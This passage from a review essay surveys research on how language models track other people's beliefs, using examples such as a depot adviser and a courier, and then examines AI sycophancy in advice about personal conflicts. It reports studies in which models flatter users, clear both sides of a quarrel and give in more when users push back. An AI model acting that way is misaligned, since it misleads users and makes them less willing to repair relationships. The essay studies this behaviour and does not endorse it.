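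The standard set doesn't support such a general conclusion. Only o3 did better on belief questions than on tasks there, while GPT-5.4 did equally well on both and the two Gemini models did better on tasks. For these other three models, the gap appears only on the hard set. A program generated that set using earlier tasks as examples, 90% of which models had failed to complete. This selected for tasks that are hard to complete but not for questions that are hard to answer, and the questions seem to have become easier. Some of the gap must come from this selection. The samples may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with only 40 tasks per set.

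Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent had a fact its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never told the teammate who needed to know. In another four, agents wasted scarce messages. For example, the only agent that knew the right table first wrote to someone it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to someone it could reach.

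An adviser would make the same kind of mistake if it watched the bridge fall and phoned the courier an hour later about a wrong address.

Wagner and colleagues' position paper helps to reconcile the two sets of results by separating noticing that another mind matters from working out what it contains. They asked models how many levels of nesting each question required in two collections of belief questions. GPT-4o was nearly always right, even though the questions themselves were difficult to answer. The wording shows whose mind to think about, so such tests mostly measure the second step. The goals in Slater and colleagues' study also show this, but the tasks in the simulated house do not.

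GPT-5 can now apply a belief almost as well as it can state one, at least in a simple setting where the task specifies the belief. The results are much worse for models that have to discover for themselves that a colleague lacks a fact, although GPT-5 wasn't among the seven models tested. This second situation is the relevant one at the depot, where the decision-maker asks about a parcel. Labs have released stronger models since both studies.

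### When the model's own view gets in the way

A model that considers another agent can still give too much weight to its own position. Researchers have looked for this bias in how models treat their own information, visual perspective and preferences.

Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a user's statement of a false belief and asked whether the user held it. The models often failed to acknowledge the belief, and did better when the mistaken person was a third party than when it was the user. If the courier says "I believe the bridge is open" when it is closed, a good adviser has to recognize that she believes this and also tell her that it's wrong. An adviser that only corrects the fact may miss other plans she has made that depend on the bridge being open.

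Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees What?*, studied what models can see. They adapted the director task, in which Savitsky and colleagues' listeners had to ignore a toy mouse that only they could see. One copy of OpenAI's o3-mini played the director, who asks for an object from a fixed position. Another played the matcher, which can move around, open containers, ask questions and take an object. There were seven scenarios with five trials each. Without any worked examples to learn from, the matcher's first choice was correct this often in the most telling ones:

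| Scenario | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| Matcher sees two matching objects, director sees only the target | 5 of 5 |
| Both see two matching objects, and the target is nearer the matcher | 5 of 5 |
| Both see two matching objects, and the wrong one is nearer | 1 of 5 |
| Matcher sees only a wrong match, director sees only the target | 2 of 5 |
| Matcher sees only a wrong match, director sees both | 0 of 5 |

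The second and third rows suggest that the matcher just takes the nearest object that fits the description. That works when the target is closer, which would explain the first row. There the matcher ignored an object that the director couldn't see, so it seemed to take the director's perspective flawlessly.

In the last two rows, the director can see an object that the matcher can't, and a tempting wrong object is in plain view. The matcher often took the wrong one. Annese and colleagues attribute this to difficulty imagining what might be in places only the director can see. They also list as a failure a scenario in which the target was hidden from the matcher and nothing else matched the request, but their results show a correct first choice in every trial of that scenario. The matcher could evidently search for an object it couldn't see, as long as no visible object seemed to fit the request.

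Heller and Brown-Schmidt say experimenters have neglected this half of the problem, estimating what a partner privately knows. Suppose the courier calls to say that she'll "use the crossing". The adviser knows of only one crossing, the fallen bridge, and may rush to correct her when she is standing beside a ford that nobody at the depot has heard of. Five trials per scenario is very few, and o3-mini is now an old model. Annese and colleagues also gave the matcher examples of good reasoning from the other six scenarios, but these did not consistently improve the results.

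*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own preferences affect its judgement of other people's. Two language models negotiated over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it. The researchers then had a model read transcripts of 160 negotiations as an outsider and name the issue that mattered most to one of the parties. The outsider also had its own points table, supposedly for similar deals.

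The researchers then changed only the outsider's table. When the table matched the party's real priorities, the outsider identified the top priority 66.6% of the time. When the table reversed them, accuracy fell to 51.6%. The transcript was identical in both cases, so a reader relying on it should have given the same answer. By comparison, rewriting the party's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and describing the party as senior or junior didn't change it.

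Li and colleagues call this projection. Krueger and Clement explain the argument that a little projection is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the other person. But the outsider here had a whole negotiation as evidence, so a 15-point swing seems too large.

In the original version of the test, before the researchers altered the table, the outsider was right 53.8% of the time. Compared with that, having the same priorities as the party added about 13 points, while having the opposite priorities took away only about 2. Most of the difference between these two results is therefore unearned success with someone similar. An adviser who is similar to the decision-maker might look very perceptive about them for this reason, and be only moderately good with anyone else.

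The model's confidence averaged 0.54 when it was right about the top priority and 0.52 when it was wrong, so confidence was not a useful sign of error. Participants in the negotiation identified the other side's priority 51.2% of the time, about as often as outsiders did.

The negotiators were better at predicting what their partners thought of them. They predicted the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only about half the time. Li and colleagues suggest that both sides read the same conversation and draw the same conclusions from it, right or wrong. Two agents with a shared history could likewise agree about a courier they had both misjudged.

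The models reached a deal in 96% of negotiations, but in 77% of those deals they missed the best outcome on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A random choice among acceptable deals would have done about as well on that issue. Li and colleagues don't name the models, and a single model did all the reading, so their figures may not apply to the strongest models.

### Working out beliefs from what others do

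The agents in those negotiations could talk, but the adviser at the depot may have only the courier's movements as evidence. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is harder for models than using beliefs they are given.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated the two with a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two places, and the seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs that form explicit beliefs about what the other player will do next, so the researchers could look up those exact beliefs at any moment.

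GPT-5.4 estimated these beliefs poorly from the history of play. Its average squared error was 0.027, while always answering "50%" would have given 0.013. When the researchers supplied the correct belief, the model made the best choice 96% of the time, compared with 67% when it relied on its own estimate. These percentages come from only 54 decisions, and a simple rule could turn the supplied belief into a good choice. Even so, they suggest that a model will give much better advice if someone tells it "the courier hasn't heard" than if it has to infer this from her route.

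Xie and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents' moves, always giving it the opponent's type and settings during training. When they withheld these details, its error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained it further, leaving the details out of half the examples. This produced an error 32% lower than the same amount of further training with the details always included, though the benefit varied with the opponent. The original model had learned to depend on details that were always present in its training. An adviser could develop a similar dependence if it has only worked with a decision-maker whose knowledge it can take for granted.

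*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this kind of inference among three AI traders. They bought and sold a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each trader had a private clue, and the three clues together settled the answer. A trader who thinks the price is too low buys, which pushes the price up, and the others can try to infer what the buyer knows. Aumann's two people with separate coin tosses similarly work out each other's evidence from the numbers they announce. Perfectly rational traders would always reach the right price for the securities used in the test.

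There were four levels of difficulty, the hardest based on a puzzle about dirty faces. Suppose Ada and Ben come in from the garden, and their father says that at least one of them has a dirty face. Ben sees that Ada's face is dirty but can't tell whether his own is. Their father then asks whether either of them knows if their own face is dirty, and Ada says nothing. If Ben's face were clean, she would have known at once that hers was dirty. Ben can therefore conclude from her silence that his face is dirty too, but to do so he has to reason about what she would have done if she had seen a clean face.

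The first round of the experiment, in January 2026, used eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in 1,772 markets. At the two easier levels, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. This fell to 73% at the third level and to 50%, no better than chance, at the hardest. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models did better at the first three levels but not at the hardest, where they were confidently wrong less often and stayed close to 50% more often.

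People do no better with such puzzles, and most manage about two steps of this reasoning. The courier's case needs one or two, so the easier levels are a better guide to how a model would handle it, and models do well at those levels.

Two other findings are more directly relevant to advice. Letting the traders post public messages didn't make the markets more accurate, and in 99% of markets their public messages were on average shorter than their private notes. Traders profit from keeping their clues to themselves, so an adviser may not be as reluctant to share information. Galanis also gave the traders a summary of what had worked in earlier markets, but it didn't help them reach better prices.

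### A second copy as the adviser

Two copies of a language model can have exactly the same history, whereas two people can share one only approximately. One copy can act while another, reading the same text, advises it. Both then have the same observations and, apart from some randomness in how they choose words, the same way of reasoning.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an adviser of this kind, though the study wasn't designed around shared history. In each of 160 scenarios, three to five agents, all running on the same model, had to complete a workplace task by exchanging public or private messages. Each agent had some facts it could share with anyone, some it could share only in private messages, and some it had to keep secret. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that an employee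 is on protected leave.

In the condition with an adviser, which the researchers call a coach, every turn began with a separate request to the same model. The coach read exactly what its agent had seen so far, then wrote a short note about what the others wanted, what they seemed to believe about the agent and where secrets might leak. The agent read the note and decided what to do. In another condition, the model kept a record of what each of the others knew and wanted, and updated it as messages came in. A third condition used a checklist for protecting secrets that did not mention what others might think or want.

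The score combines how well agents shared what they should, asked for what they needed, did so promptly and kept secrets. It runs from 0 to 1, and a failure on any of the four lowers it towards 0.

| Model | No help | Checklist | Coach | Running record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
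| Qwen3-235B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

All six models did better with the coach than with the checklist or no help. Serious breaches of secrecy fell from 31% of scenarios without help to 13% with the coach. A copy with no information of its own can therefore give useful advice about agents who know different things, as theory allows.

It is less certain how much of the benefit came from thinking about other minds, because the coach also gave the model extra time to think about anything. Using GPT-4o, YS and colleagues checked this for the running record by comparing it with a record of the same size and structure that covered only the agent's own plans. The plans-only record scored 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the checklist and 0.40 for the record about other people, so organised notes helped even when they left other people out, though less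 than notes about them did. Nobody ran an equivalent check on the coach.

The agents were worst at asking others for information, and the coach did little to help. Even GPT-5 with a coach scored only 0.29 for asking the right people the right questions. When agents failed to get information from others, 80% of the time it was because they had never asked anyone. An adviser that doesn't know whether the courier has heard about the bridge should suggest calling her, but these results give little reason to expect that a model would.

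The experiment also had no coach that was a different model from its agent or had seen something its agent hadn't, so it can't show whether a shared history made the advice worse.

There is good reason to think that copies miss the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that even different models often agree on the same wrong answer. Copies of one model should agree more often still. If each of two advisers overlooks the courier's ignorance with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

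chance that both overlook it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. If the errors were independent, both would miss the problem 4% of the time, so a second adviser would catch most of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.8, both miss it about 17% of the time (0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16), so adding the second adviser lowers the miss rate by only 3 percentage points. The second adviser's agreement is also poor evidence that the plan is sound, because when one overlooks the courier, the other does too 84% of the time.

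Du and colleagues (2023) tested debate among several copies of a language model. The copies answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, which improved accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions. Copies that start with different answers can expose mistakes in each other's reasoning. But if they all start from the same oversight, none of them points it out, and several rounds of discussion can make the group more confident without adding new information.

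The coach in the workplace scenarios probably helped because of its task rather than any difference in how it thinks. It had to say what every other agent wanted and believed, which the acting copy might never have asked itself. At the depot, asking a second copy "Is this plan all right?" encourages it to repeat the first copy's reasoning. Asking it to list everyone the plan depends on, and what each of them has seen since eleven o'clock, makes the courier hard to overlook.

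### Inside the models

Test scores can't show how a model arrives at its answers. Sahin and colleagues looked inside two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Google's Gemma-2-27B, as they solved simple false-belief stories. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In a matching version, she watches the truck move.

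Sahin and colleagues focused on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920 of them in 48 layers. To find out what a head does, they ran the model on two versions of a story, copied the head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

They found two largely separate groups of attention heads. Those in the middle-to-late layers respond to whether Alice's belief differs from the current state of the world, and those in later layers retrieve the answer, either the old location or the new one. When the two versions differed in both the truth of Alice's belief and the correct answer, the sum of the two groups' effects predicted the combined effect with a correlation of 0.98.

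The same heads do this for things that have no mind. In one set of stories, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. Another set of tests uses short computer programs that either make a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, or give the list a second name, so that a change to the list appears under both names. In Qwen2.5-14B, the pattern of effects across heads in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code.

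Sahin and colleagues then extracted the signal for "out of date" from one kind of problem and added it to another. On the belief stories, the signal from photographs shifted the model's answers slightly more than the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from code was 75% as strong. Transfer to the code problems was weaker, with signals from beliefs and photographs having less than 40% of the effect of the signal from code. The models therefore seem to solve the belief stories with a general mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world.

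This counts against the suspicion that models merely recite familiar stories about Sally and her marble, because a memorised story would not help with a list in a computer program. It is also fairly encouraging for an adviser that knows the truth, because the model keeps both locations available and selects one. That is closer to Heller and Brown-Schmidt's idea of holding two perspectives side by side than to starting from one's own view and adjusting it.

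The findings are less reassuring about cases where people differ from photographs. Unlike a photograph, the courier might hear news from a passing driver, and the driver might be wrong. Each story had only one change to track, and Sahin and colleagues haven't tested whether the mechanism works when someone's belief changes several times or when there are several people at once. A signal that a record is out of date is enough when there is one record and two possible answers. If the courier thinks the bridge is standing, the customer thinks it is closed for repairs and the ferryman knows that it fell, the model also has to match each version to the right person.

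The stories also ask directly where Alice will look. A mechanism that answers this question correctly needn't be active when the question is about a parcel, which may be why models can pass false-belief tests and still fail to give a partner the information it needs. Sahin and colleagues didn't examine such cases. They also can't rule out other mechanisms that deal only with beliefs, and both models are much smaller than the leading ones. They propose next using stories with three or more possible locations, or with two characters who believe different things.

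## AI advisers that hear only the user's side

People often ask chatbots about their disputes with others, and the chatbot gets only one side's account. Suppose the decision-maker at the depot complains that the courier ignored three calls that afternoon, and asks a language model whether to fire her. To advise well, the model has to consider the courier's perspective, including that she may have been riding through a valley with no signal.

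An AI model that hears only the user's side is the nearest everyday case to an adviser with a shared history, but the match is imperfect. The model has the decision-maker's description rather than the events themselves, and the description may leave out that two of the calls went to an old number. The decision-maker also has a stake in the answer, which creates a risk of flattery that isn't present in a question about a parcel. Researchers have mostly measured whether models blame the user, not whether they correctly infer what the absent person believed.

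Being present wouldn't guarantee a shared view either. According to research on couples reviewed in *ASIDE* (2026), partners can experience the same argument very differently while believing they understand each other.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user excessively. On a set of 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions or plans 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The paper's summary says that models endorse users "49% more often", but a chart in The Decoder shows that the gaps are in percentage points.

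These rates exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 requests (29%), so the result shows which way models lean when they take a position.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of the posts. The forum's readers had also heard only the writer's side, so a one-sided account can contain enough to show that its author behaved badly.

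Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations, out of a million from March and April 2026, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of these concerned relationships. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. In the relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

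The 25% isn't comparable with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because many of Anthropic's users were presumably in the right and the grading criteria were different. The grader was also one of Anthropic's own models. Still, these are real conversations, and they suggest that advice about other people is particularly prone to this problem.

### Hearing each party in turn

A model that disagrees with Reddit may just have different moral standards. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by presenting each conflict from both sides. The study used 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other party's point of view. In one original post, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her that she knows nothing. In the rewrite, the mother tells the story. A model then judged whether the narrator was in the wrong in each version,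 so if it cleared the daughter, it should have blamed the mother.

On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

The test can't fully distinguish favouring the narrator from being lenient with everyone. Models had only two possible answers, so they couldn't answer that both parties, or neither, had behaved badly. A model that cleared 80% of narrators at random would clear both parties in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8). The difference hardly matters to users, since each would still hear that they had done nothing wrong.

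Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. But real narrators also leave things out. If the mother doesn't mention the insult, a model that clears her may be judging her story correctly but failing to account for how her daughter might tell it differently.

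Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in spring 2026 with 1,000 pairs and newer models. They submitted the same stories through both the developer interface and the public apps. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

| Model | Developer interface | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
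| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both parties about twice as often in the app as through the developer interface. Apps often add instructions, perhaps to make the model warmer, but the study can't show which feature caused the difference or why DeepSeek's model cleared both parties less often in the app. Most earlier research used the developer interface, so it may have underestimated how often the public gets this kind of answer.

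Cheng and colleagues' benchmark also scores replies for comforting language, vague guidance and acceptance of the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these scores count warmth as sycophancy, and calls the paired stories a more direct test of endorsement. An adviser can say that being ignored is frustrating without implying that the courier ignored the decision-maker on purpose.

### Why models side with the narrator

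A model might endorse both parties because it fails to work out how the conflict looked to the absent party, or because it works this out and still tells users what they want to hear. Taking the user out of the conflict is one way to separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues did this by rewriting the stories in the third person, so that the model was judging someone other than the user.

| Model | Cleared both parties: first person | Cleared both parties: third person | Comforted both parties: first person | Comforted both parties: third person |
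|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The comforting language mostly disappeared, as expected if it was meant to please the user, but the verdicts hardly changed. So trying to please the user can't be the main reason these models clear both sides. They may instead be accepting whichever version of events they read, or judging everyone leniently.

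Changing the question has a much larger effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gave four models posts from the same Reddit forum. When the instructions asked for a verdict and then an explanation, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. This fell to 9.2% when the models received just the post and could reply freely. Many of the free replies offered support and practical advice, and 21% reached no verdict.

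The models could therefore often find fault with the narrator from the narrator's own words, but usually didn't say so unless asked to judge. This resembles the gap between stating a belief and applying it in the tests of language models. It suggests that the models weren't simply unable to see the other side, but it doesn't show that they were holding back a judgement, because they may never have made one without being asked for a verdict. Another model also sorted the free replies into verdicts, and that sorting is imprecise.

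Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how the narrators told their stories. In one post, a man tries to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models at first said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, the share of narrators whom the models blamed rose by 1.9 percentage points when the researchers added this kind of self-justification, whereas it would have fallen if the models were only trying to please the user.

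Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%, but retelling it in the first person without the forum's usual phrases still altered 21.3%. Much of the instability therefore comes from how a story is written rather than who tells it.

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three models directly about an absent person in 24 ambiguous situations, using March 2025 data collection. In one, a woman laughs all evening at what her date says, then leaves without mentioning another meeting. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the interpretation open. The standard was strict, since a reply failed if its advice assumed one interpretation. By a looser standard, 29 replies settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant.

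When the user was involved in the situation, 36% of replies developed the user's own interpretation and 8% replaced it with a different one. When the user asked about somebody else's situation, the figures were 19% and 17%. The models seem to have favoured the user's view somewhat, but they also settled on an answer too readily when the user was not involved. The percentages are rough because one researcher did the coding and the counts are small.

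Models do better when asked for several possibilities. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 stories about someone's puzzling behaviour and asked for a list of plausible explanations. The models mostly offered neutral ones, and stated fewer than 5% of them with high certainty. Where an explanation reflected on the narrator, it was favourable 18% of the time and unfavourable 10%.

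The researchers then asked three more times without adding evidence. They scored the replies from −100 to 100, combining how favourable the explanations were to the narrator with how confidently the model stated them. The average score rose from 3.8 to 17.7. The last question asked for a clearer answer, but asking it at the start of a conversation produced less confident and less favourable replies. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, and users pushed back most often about relationships.

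Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Models can usually describe another side if asked, but they often don't look for it unprompted, and they side even more with users who press them. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less likely to accept the user's framing when it was also asked for two opposite perspectives. On general requests for advice, it accepted the framing 34 percentage points more often than people did without that added request, and 9 points less often than people did with it.

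It is still unknown how accurately models understand the absent person, because none of these studies compared a model's account of that person's thoughts with the person's own. To test this, researchers would need to collect both sides of real quarrels, show the model one side, and check its inferences against the other.

### What one-sided advice does to the quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of endorsement in three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with an AI model set up either to endorse or to challenge them.

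| Experiment | Belief in being right, after endorsement | Willingness to repair the relationship, after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live conversations, participants who received endorsement were less willing to apologise or make amends than those who received criticism, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

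The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which may partly explain why they made people less willing to make amends. This difference is weak evidence about whether ordinary models overlook the absent person, because the researchers had chosen or set up these replies to take the user's side.

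Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for advice. They often described the endorsing models as objective or fair. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an adviser has considered everyone involved, and training models on user ratings may make the problem worse.

In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), young adults in the United States worried that a chatbot would act confidently on one person's story, and one participant asked that it not make the other person seem like a villain.

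To make its models less sycophantic, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitate the ways users push back, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. The new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic made the test hard by starting the models partway through real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. Many other things changed between the two models, so the company can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

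### Anticipating rivals in Diplomacy

An adviser in the board game Diplomacy gets closer to sharing the user's experience. Seven players negotiate, write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. A good move therefore depends on what the others will do, and they may have lied about it.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes Pholus, an adviser built from CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy better than most people. Pholus has access to the board and the messages of the player it is advising, so it doesn't have to rely on the player's description of the game, as a chatbot must when a user tells it about a quarrel. It can suggest moves, messages to other players, or both.

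The researchers ran 12 games with 41 people. Every turn, they randomly assigned each player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained the most territory with both. Suggested moves alone helped a little, and suggested messages alone were associated with slightly worse results. The researchers estimate that advice brought complete beginners to the level of experienced players, although beginners accepted only a third of the suggested moves and 6% of the suggested messages.

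The effects were small. Having no advice lowered a player's expected gain by about 0.05 territories per turn, or one territory every twenty turns. The trial also didn't measure whether players became better at predicting their rivals. They may have benefited simply from seeing strong moves.

Pholus's clearest weakness was in judging what its own player wanted. When the player wanted an alliance, Pholus sometimes recommended attacking the prospective ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice reflected the move CICERO would choose in that position rather than the player's goals. This looks like projection onto the player, and it happened even though Pholus had seen the same board and messages.

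In one game, a player who had taken Warsaw from Russia expected to lose it on the next turn. Pholus, the adviser, suggested ways to deflect Russia's questions about the attack. The player ignored these suggestions, asked Turkey to help defend the city, and held it. It was useful to consider what Turkey might be willing to do, and the player did so without the adviser's help.

### Hearing every side

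A mediator hears from everyone involved, so it doesn't have to guess what an absent person thinks. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model in this role with small groups who disagreed about political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. The model drafted a statement that the whole group might support, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to ones human mediators wrote.

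A mediator also can't privately tell each party that they are right, as many models do in the paired stories, because everyone reads the same statement. The couples who shared a chatbot in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) often described it as a neutral facilitator that could bring their views together. But their impression is weak evidence that it was neutral, since people also called the flattering models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments fair.

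Mediation needs everyone's cooperation and a common aim. A Diplomacy player wouldn't want to share an adviser with the player controlling Russia, and someone deciding whether to leave a violent partner may need advice that the partner never sees. An adviser that has only one account can still consider what the absent person would say about it and present the answer as a guess. For example, if a decision-maker is about to dismiss a courier for ignoring three calls, the adviser could ask which number the depot rang and suggest hearing the courier's explanation first.
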